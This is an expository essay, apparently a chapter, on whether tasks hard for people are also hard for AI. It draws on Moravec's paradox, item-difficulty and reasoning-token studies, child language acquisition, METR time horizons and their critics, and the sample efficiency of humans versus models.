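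Narayanan's argument removes the main evidence for a negative correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for AI, but it doesn't establish a positive one. Nobody knows the actual correlation, partly because tasks don't come in natural units. Adding two numbers could count as one task or as a billion. A forecaster could choose a fixed list, such as everything people do in paid work, weighted by hours spent, but the answer would hold only for that list.

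Most of Narayanan's examples still stand, though a task can change category as AI improves. Object recognition was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012. It then became easy for both people and AI, and people stopped mentioning it. When AI masters a task that was hard for both, that task becomes an example of the paradox, so progress in AI can make the paradox look truer. Deciphering ancient scripts may be starting to make this shift. AFP reported in October 2026 that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers, although a cipher usually hides a known language and an ancient script may record an unknown one. Narayanan also lists NP-complete problems. Nobody has found a method for these that stays fast on every large case, but software solves many of the cases that come up in practice.

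Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which planned how to stack blocks by following formal rules. Such programs worked in closed domains, where the rules are complete, but failed in open ones such as law or medicine, where reasoning depends on common sense and knowledge of the world. Moravec accepted that human reasoning rests on much older sensory and motor knowledge. Narayanan suggests that, if so, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to acquire easily. He thinks AI is limited in law because no verifier can check millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. The AI proofs in mathematics fit this distinction fairly well, since a computer can check a formal proof, though they also show how far a machine can go where such checking is possible.

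Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox does practical harm by encouraging people to expect superhuman reasoning soon, because a computer mastered chess, and to assume that robots are a distant concern, because movement is hard. The breakthrough in vision surprised the field even though most of the ideas behind deep learning existed before *Mind Children* came out.

### Correlation within a domain

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two questions. One is whether the multiplication problems that are harder for people are also harder for AI. The other is whether multiplication as a whole is harder than recognising objects for both people and AI. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI can be positively correlated in one of these comparisons and negatively correlated in the other.

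Suppose that people get 10%, 50% and 90% of three increasingly long kinds of multiplication wrong when they work in their heads, and a machine gets 0%, 1% and 2% wrong. On three increasingly cluttered sets of photographs, people's error rates are 1%, 2% and 3%, and the machine's are 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation between human and machine error rates is perfect within each domain, but about −0.65 across all six pairs. We would expect something like this on Erdil's account, since evolution refined human vision as a whole and didn't prepare people for long multiplication at all.

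*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the first question. It tested 32 language models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. Each item had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, meant to represent the percentage of people who would fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling one seven-letter word scored 50. All the models did worse as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM family of models on addition.

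Those correlations overstate how well human difficulty predicts success on a single item. Zhou and colleagues ranked the items, divided them into 30 groups and compared the groups' averages, which removes most of the variation between individual items. Except on the science questions, the difficulty scores also came from simple features, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carried digits in a sum. The researchers chose these features because they matched what people expected to find hard.

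The models were also unreliable on tasks that people find easy. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then get 3,913 plus 92 wrong. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% correct even on the easiest items, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study excluded models that use tools or long chains of reasoning, so its error rates are out of date.

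Other evidence suggests that the link is weaker for individual items. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) estimated how hard each item was for people and for small neural networks in two language tasks, and found a positive but imperfect correlation in both. Noise in the human data doesn't explain the imperfection, because difficulty estimates from two halves of the human answers correlated at about 0.99. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 168 combinations of recent models and prompts on 502 multiple-choice reading questions, and found a correlation of 0.315 between how often students and models picked each wrong option. The models shared some of the students' mistakes, but a teacher couldn't use them to predict which wrong answer a class would choose.

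The newest models often make too few mistakes to compare with people's. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* gave people and models short statements followed by a question. An older model, Llama-2-70b, was less confident on items about reciprocal actions, where people also made more errors. GPT-5 answered everything correctly. When a model gets a perfect score, its accuracy doesn't vary between items, so its correlation with human difficulty can't be calculated, even if the same features still require more processing from the model.

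For images, a common measure of human difficulty is time. *How hard can it be?* (2017) recorded how long people took to decide whether a given kind of object appeared in each of 11,540 photographs. That time can depend on clutter and on the number and size of the objects, which could plausibly make images harder for a network as well. The way images are selected can bias these comparisons too. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested 24 people on 49 images each, 15 of which showed rotated objects that a particular network had already misclassified. This is a sensible way to learn how well people recognize objects that a network gets wrong. But because images were selected using the network's errors, the sample can't show how human and machine difficulty correlate over images in general.

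### Effort instead of errors

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can measure how hard a problem is for a model even when it answers every problem correctly. They count the tokens, or fragments of text, that the model produces while working on a problem, and compare the count with the time people take. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who gave people and models the same seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer.

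The study bears on both questions above. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that its correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across the seven tasks. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025). Hu and Wang then tested two other models on six of the tasks and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks and about 0.89 across them. Changing the models' effort setting made almost no difference.

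A correlation of 0.97 suggests that human effort is a good guide to a model's effort across several kinds of reasoning, though it is based on only seven points. It has little bearing on Moravec's paradox, which compares reasoning with movement. All seven points are reasoning problems that a person can answer at a screen, and none involves walking or catching a ball. The researchers also chose problems that both people and models could attempt, which leaves out many of the cases that made the paradox famous.

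Some of the link may also come from the length of the problems. People take longer to read a longer question, and a model may write more in reply. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), where the task was to choose the better explanation for something, item length correlated with human response time at 0.67. A clear link remained for the model GPT-OSS-120B after the researchers removed the effect of length. Hu and Wang did not correct their main figures for length, but they also checked whether particular complications, such as a third number in a sum, led the models to write more, and found that they did in 47 of 48 comparisons.

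The link doesn't hold for every model. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built on invented words and found that one model, o4-mini, tended to spend more tokens where people were slower, but reasoning models in general didn't. The training method also matters. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for the larger models and 0.34 for the smaller ones.

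Token counts also measure how much computation a model uses, while most forecasts are about whether it succeeds. A model can write at length and get the right answer, or fail after writing very little. The evaluation group METR has compared models' success with the time skilled people need for a task, which is closer to what forecasters want to know.

### Abilities that children develop early

The most direct recent support for Moravec comes from tests of abilities that develop in infancy and early childhood. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 230 models that accept images as well as text, using 1,503 questions about pictures and videos that covered 12 abilities. One ability is object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. A typical question shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and moving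 the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

Li and colleagues found that models did worse on abilities that children acquire early than on those they acquire later. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models whose scores are listed in detail, scored 57% on object permanence and 55% on working out what another person can see, while people scored 88% and 92%. On tool use, which the researchers place in the last stage of development, o1 scored 98% and people scored 92%. Larger models were generally better at the later abilities, but size helped much less on seven of the nine earlier ones. Larger models did worse than smaller ones at seeing things from another person's viewpoint.

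Whether the data support the paradox depends on how we measure human difficulty. Models tended to do worse on abilities that children acquire earlier. But adults found all 12 abilities fairly easy, scoring between 72% and 92%. If we measure difficulty by adults' accuracy instead, the published scores for people and o1 have a correlation of about 0.23 across the 12 abilities, which is weakly positive but hard to distinguish from zero with so few points.

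The pattern by age had exceptions. The model o1 scored 88% on perceptual constancy, which includes knowing that an object doesn't shrink as it moves away, though infants acquire this very early. The questions also require reading and choosing among written answers, which a baby who looks longer at an impossible event doesn't have to do. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the low scores may not describe models from late 2026.

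### The order in which children and models learn language

Language allows a closer comparison, since children and language models both learn it and researchers can record when each learns a particular item. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, from different random starting points and tested their grammar throughout training. They compared the results with data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to six years, who produce simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what" or "who", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". The corresponding skills appeared in the same order in 46 of the 48 models.

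If each model had been equally likely to follow any of the six possible orders, only about eight would have matched. But the 48 models shared a design and a body of training text and tended to learn everything in a similar order, so they are closer to one observation than to 48, and a single order of three items would match by chance one time in six. The measures also differed, since a child had to produce the construction in speech, while a model only had to assign a higher probability to a sentence with the correct verb form than to one with the wrong form.

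A model can often pass that test by making the verb agree with the nearest noun. On sentences where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models never scored above chance with relative clauses. They had apparently not learned this last structure, even though their overall scores made it look as if they had. Evanson and colleagues add that simple sentences are both more common and less complex than nested ones, and either difference could produce the order of learning.

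*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) compares when children and four kinds of language model learn 611 words that are common in young children's vocabularies. It counts a word as learned by children at the age when half of them say it, and by a model at the point in training when its predictions of the word have improved halfway from chance to the best level it reaches.

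Word frequency explained 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned a word, but only 1% of the variation in when children did. Children learn words for concrete things earlier, but concreteness made no significant difference to when the models learned a word. Children learn short words first, whereas the models learned long ones first, perhaps because short words tend to have more meanings. Both children and three of the four models learned words later if those words usually occur in long sentences.

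So the tasks that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for AI, even within a single domain. A longer sum is harder for both people and language models because there are more steps to get right. With early vocabulary, the sources of difficulty differ. A toddler can see and hold a ball, but "because" doesn't refer to anything they can see or hold. A model trained only on text encounters both as words alone, and "because" appears far more often.

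The models in that study were trained on books and Wikipedia, so the mismatch might have come from the training text instead of how the models learn. Later work makes this less likely. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, trained small models on three sets of text that resembled children's input to different degrees, and tried several definitions of when a model has learned a word. The order in which the models learned words did not correlate strongly with children's under any of these definitions.

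In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) used small models and child-scale data, including transcripts of what children hear and say at home. They first predicted when children learn each word from its frequency, concreteness and word class. Adding the order in which models learned the words didn't improve the prediction, and the remaining correlation was −0.085. They also trained models on the speech recorded around each of 20 children. These models weakly predicted which words that child could already say, but a count of how often each word occurred did slightly better.

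## Human working time and years of training as predictors of AI success

Most forecasts about AI concern work such as repairing software or running an experiment. Researchers have mostly measured how hard such work is for people by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. In March 2025, METR turned this measure into a scale for AI systems, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

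### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, a file of commands for the computer. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Each task comes with a verifier, which is code that scores every answer automatically.

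The researchers then timed people on the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. METR's own staff did the tasks that take under a minute. For most of the others, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which leaves out about half the attempts on the longer tasks. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. The researchers had no usable times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

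Each model attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people. Kwa and colleagues marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function, which turns any number into a probability, and p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes people time t. The fit gives h and β. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

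Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These two figures are enough to estimate its probability of success, p, on a task of any length t, using p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon. When p is 0.8, (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so β = log 4 / log(59/15), or about 1.01. An eight-hour task is 480/59 = 8.1 times as long as the 50% horizon, which gives p = 1/(1 + 8.1^1.01), or about 11%. Because β is close to 1, doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds of success.

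The 11% is an average over a set of tasks, so it may not hold for a particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The slope in the example is also approximate. In March 2026, METR corrected its original fits, which had included a penalty term by mistake (METR, 2026).

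Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually runs for less than two hours, though people sometimes read the horizon as the time it can work on its own. The horizon also excludes the time people spent learning the skill. Speeding up the trading tool takes eight hours for someone who can already program graphics processors. Anyone else would first need weeks or months of study, which would not count towards the length of the task.

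### How well working time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues compared the models' average success on each task with the logarithm of the time people took. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.83). Most studies of single test questions have found a much weaker relation between human and machine difficulty.

The match is so close partly because averaging over models removes many of the peculiarities of any one model, and partly because the tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Almost any measure of difficulty would separate choosing a file from writing code for a graphics processor. Predicting which of two one-hour tasks a model will fail is harder. Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success on a task with the success predicted from the task's length. The differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between models, so models tend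 to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, for reasons other than length.

A task's length doesn't fully predict whether an AI will succeed at it, partly because of what METR calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues gave each of the longer tasks a point for every one of 16 features that make real work difficult, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point lowered success by about 8%, compared with what the task's length predicted. The average task had 3.2 points and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Success improved at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, but this doesn't show whether the same holds for work much messier than these tasks.

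The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR gave five software problems from its own work to contractors, who needed 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the code. Suppose a maintainer fixes a bug in 20 minutes and contractors need between 100 minutes and six hours. For a model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve, the formula gives a 75% chance of success based on the maintainer's time, but only 37% to 14% based on the contractors' times. The models METR tried did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times and worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises people to interpret a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

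A model's horizon can be very different outside software. Nine months after the paper, one of its main authors at METR wrote that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. A model with a one-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds on such tasks. Human time can therefore rank tasks well within a domain but still poorly predict which domain AI will master first.

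Even within software, a proxy for working time can fail to predict AI success. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and the METR researcher says he still doesn't know why. Prices may also depend on urgency or on how well a client can judge the work. If so, the result is stronger evidence that price is a poor measure of working time than that working time is a poor measure of difficulty.

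### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues also plotted each model's 50% horizon against its release date, which shows the progress of the field rather than how a single system learns. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 212 days (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days), and the 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate.

If that growth continued, a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. This forecast depends far more on the rate of growth than on the starting point. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so reaching a month would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas if each doubling took twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

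Growth has in fact been faster. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but every 89 days since 2024. With the old set, the figure since 2024 was 109 days, so the choice of tasks alone shortened the estimate by nearly a fifth. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three, including METR's horizon. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

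By then the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March she thought her forecast was much too low. But the confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time, and it had few tasks that long. It also had to guess how long people would take on many of them. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

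*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. If growth instead stayed at tenfold a year from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, horizons would pass 167 hours around spring 2027, more than two years before the original paper's central estimate of late 2029. The 2027 date is extrapolated over nearly four doublings from a very uncertain starting point.

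In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

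METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on programming tasks doesn't show how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

### Witkin's and Naam's criticisms

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased group of METR's peers. METR concedes much of the first point, acknowledging in its paper that a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, that the tasks never involve working with others, and that the task environment seldom changes while someone is working.

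METR argues that errors in the human times would shift every horizon without much affecting the rate of growth. When its researchers multiplied each task's length by a random error, the trend barely changed. They also say it makes little difference whether GPT-2, the oldest model on the chart, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later, a half-second start implies a doubling every 172 days, and a three-second start implies one every 216 days. The doubling time from a line through all the models would change somewhat less. These estimates are accurate enough for a long-run trend but leave room for doubt about shorter periods. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

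In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's scale with data from inside AI companies. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculates that AI agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasters have estimated the horizons of recent models by converting the models' scores on a general index of capabilities to METR's scale. Their estimates at 80% success are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

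METR would expect some of this gap, because employees know their own projects and so finish tasks faster than METR's contractors. Naam says they could be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests a possible explanation for the rest. It estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

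If we fit METR's formula to these two figures, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, β is about 0.66, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 5.4 times that 50% horizon, which is within the 5 to 18 times that separated maintainers from contractors. But the 80% horizon is only an eighth of the 50% horizon, whereas for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter. On this rough calculation, much of Naam's gap exists because agents at OpenAI fail fairly often even at short tasks. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, though, and METR and OpenAI didn't measure the same models or define tasks the same way.

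Success at OpenAI also varied greatly with the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, while doubling a task's length lowered success by 11 percentage points. These jobs may differ in length too, and OpenAI's human times are estimates. Even so, the kind of task is probably a better guide than its length for an employee deciding what to hand over.

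Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar. METR agrees that some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more, but says it can't measure horizons at that level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve implies a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds, but this assumes the curve keeps its shape where there is least evidence. To check the figure, METR would need around 300 varied tasks of each length, with hardly any faults, because even a perfect model couldn't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

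### What more time or money buys

A time horizon also doesn't show how much a model could gain from a larger budget. In the original study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. On tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, any result short of the threshold counted as a failure. Researchers have to plot performance against budget to see how people and agents use extra resources.

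*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. An agent can read the code and try a first idea within minutes, while a person may spend much of the first two hours learning how the program works. But the agents of 2024 gained less from each additional hour than the experts did.

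In July 2026 METR's researchers were still looking for a good way to summarise such curves in one number. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one proposal, the expenditure horizon. METR compares the improvement that people and an agent achieve for the same amount of money, including the agent's running costs and the computation for experiments. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two improvements are equal. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

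METR estimated the human working time behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the main contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, with most of those hours going to ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain cost roughly $2,500.

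If an agent gains 1% with its first $1,000 and nothing after that, its expenditure horizon is $2,500, because people need $2,500 to gain 1%. The last $1,500 of the agent's budget still bought no improvement. In METR's trial, six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

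The test was hard because the models started from a program that people had already improved 78 times. The human cost was an average over the whole contest, including early improvements that may have been easier to find. If the next 1% improvement would cost people $5,000, an agent that achieved it would have a horizon of $5,000 instead of $2,500.

People may gain more from each hour if they work with a better model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight. The study measures how much time the choice of model saves a person on one task, so it can't show what either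 model would achieve alone.

RE-Bench suggested that people gain more than agents from extra time on long projects. The speedrun fits that pattern, since even the best agent was better value than people only up to about $3,300. The Decoder notes that the newest models could change that.

### Years of training

Many predictions about AI start from how long people take to learn a skill, which a time horizon leaves out. We could test whether training matters by adding a term to METR's formula:

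log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t) − γs

Here s is the number of years of training a task requires. If γ is zero, knowing s does not improve the forecast once we know how long the task takes. If γ is positive, then of two tasks that take equally long, a model is less likely to succeed at the one that requires more years of training. To estimate γ, researchers would need tasks for which t and s vary separately.

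METR's tasks are poorly suited to separating the effect of training from that of working time. Kwa and colleagues expected that someone with a few years of professional experience could do most of the longer tasks, so the required years of training, s, hardly vary among them. Within any one profession, more advanced tasks are also likely to take longer, so a correlation between training and AI failure could come entirely from working time.

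Comparisons between domains offer more variation, and here less training often goes with worse results for AI. Most adults learn to use a mouse with little instruction, while programming takes years to learn, yet models have much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight than for programming. A METR researcher estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen, a task few people need lessons for, at about two minutes. But striking examples like these can't establish how training relates to AI success across work in general.

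The US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET, covers a much wider range of work and sorts occupations into five job zones by the education, experience and training they require. Zone 1, which includes dishwashers, requires at most a few months of preparation, while zone 5 requires more than four years. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated how exposed each occupation was to language models. They counted a task as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Exposure generally rose from zone 1 to zone 4, then levelled off or fell in zone 5.

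Jobs that require more training were more exposed to language models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI mastered the quickest-learned jobs first. However, jobs that require less training involve more physical work, which a language model can't do, so the pattern may reflect the difference between manual and desk work more than any effect of training. Exposure also doesn't measure success, because people and GPT-4 judged what work a model could speed up, and nobody tested whether it would do that work correctly.

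Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 addresses the question more directly, because it estimates success on tasks that people gave to Anthropic's model Claude. Success was about 70% on tasks that required less than a high-school education and about 66% on those that required a college degree. The odds of success were therefore about 17% lower on the college-level tasks, a drop that METR's formula, with a slope near 1, would predict for a task only 20% longer. Working time made more difference among requests that businesses sent through Anthropic's programming interface, where success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on those of more than five hours.

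The figures suggest that the schooling a task requires is only weakly related to Claude's success, at least for work that people can hand over as text. They don't isolate the effect of schooling, because tasks that need a degree may also take longer. Claude itself estimated the education required, the human working time and whether it had succeeded, and it may be a lenient judge of work that only an expert could check. Users may also bring Claude only the expert tasks they think it can manage, in which case its success on expert work in general would be lower than 66%.

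## How much experience people and AI systems need

Years of schooling may predict AI success poorly because a model's training is so unlike an education, most obviously in the amount of text. A student who did nothing but read from birth to adulthood couldn't get through a thousandth of the text used to train a leading language model. Some people take this as proof that machines learn inefficiently. Others reply that people have the benefit of evolution, rich sensory experience and a very large brain. We can test each of these explanations, at least roughly.

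### Counting the words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel puts the total at about 200 million tokens, and the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions. English text has somewhat more tokens than words, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has received 50,000 times as much language as the person, and a model trained on 200 trillion has received a million times as much.

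Comparisons with older models give smaller ratios. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, calculate that DeepMind's Chinchilla model was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At about 12 million words a year, 92,000 years comes to roughly a trillion words, a tenth of the low end of Patel's range.

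All these figures compare the total amounts that people and models receive. To compare their sample efficiency, we would need both to reach the same level, and they don't. The model's trillions of tokens cover dozens of languages, along with more law, medicine and programming than any 18-year-old knows. A model that only had to match the 18-year-old might need far less text, so the factor of 50,000 doesn't measure how much worse the model is at learning.

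### Evolution as pretraining

A common objection to the comparison is that people start with the benefit of billions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random weights. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of pretraining by evolution. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome has one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses. If a leading model has 5 trillion weights, as Patel guesses, and each takes two bytes, the weights fill 10 terabytes, more than 13,000 times the size of the genome.

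Evolution therefore can't have set each of the brain's connections individually. Patel thinks it supplied something closer to the settings that engineers choose before training and the loss function that training is meant to reduce. In a brain, these would be the general layout, the rules by which connections change, and drives such as hunger and curiosity. Erdil reached a similar view in his account of Moravec's paradox.

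But a small inheritance can replace a great deal of experience. Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among a million candidates. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit of information, so the learner needs about 20 well-chosen questions. Twenty bits of inherited knowledge could make all of them unnecessary. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed an inheritance of this kind in his theory of Universal Grammar, which holds that children are born with constraints on which grammars to consider. He inferred this because the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children settle on the same complex rules, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) explains. Such constraints could easily fit into the genome's 750 megabytes. So although the genome is too small to hold inherited weights, we can't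 tell from its size how much of the gap evolution explains.

Patel's other reply doesn't depend on the genome. If pretraining only supplied what evolution gives people, a pretrained model should learn new skills with as little instruction as an educated adult needs. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, whereas a programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This argument is stronger, but it applies only to training, and models can also pick up a task from a few examples during use.

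### Prior knowledge in a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) directly measured how much prior knowledge helps by removing it piece by piece. Forty people first played a small game in which a robot climbs past hazards to reach a princess. They received no instructions but finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were, and took about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learning algorithm designed to seek out unfamiliar situations needed about 4 million actions for each version. Changing the textures alone therefore cut the ratio of machine to human experience from about 1,300 to about 600.

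The researchers then built a larger game, with a key to collect and a door to reach, and gave each version to a different group of 120 people.

| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The direction of gravity, or what the arrow keys do | about 3 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 |
| Objects became plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
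| As above, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 |
| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues removed together | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The large game was too hard for the algorithm, so Dubey and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the small one. The algorithm did about as well as before when they hid what objects were, where the objects were, or which surfaces could support the robot. It took nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the image. The designers had thus built in one piece of prior knowledge that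 people also use.

Removing the visual cues made people about 11 times slower. If people slowed down as much in the small game, they would need about 33,000 actions, and the algorithm would still need about 120 times as many. We can't attribute the remaining gap to better learning, because the players kept much of their prior knowledge. They still expected objects to fall and the left arrow to move them left, and they knew that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

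The experiment also doesn't separate what people inherit through evolution from what they learn earlier in life. People have to learn that keys open doors. But the cues whose removal hurt performance most relied on ideas that infants acquire early, such as the idea of a distinct object, which babies have by about two months.

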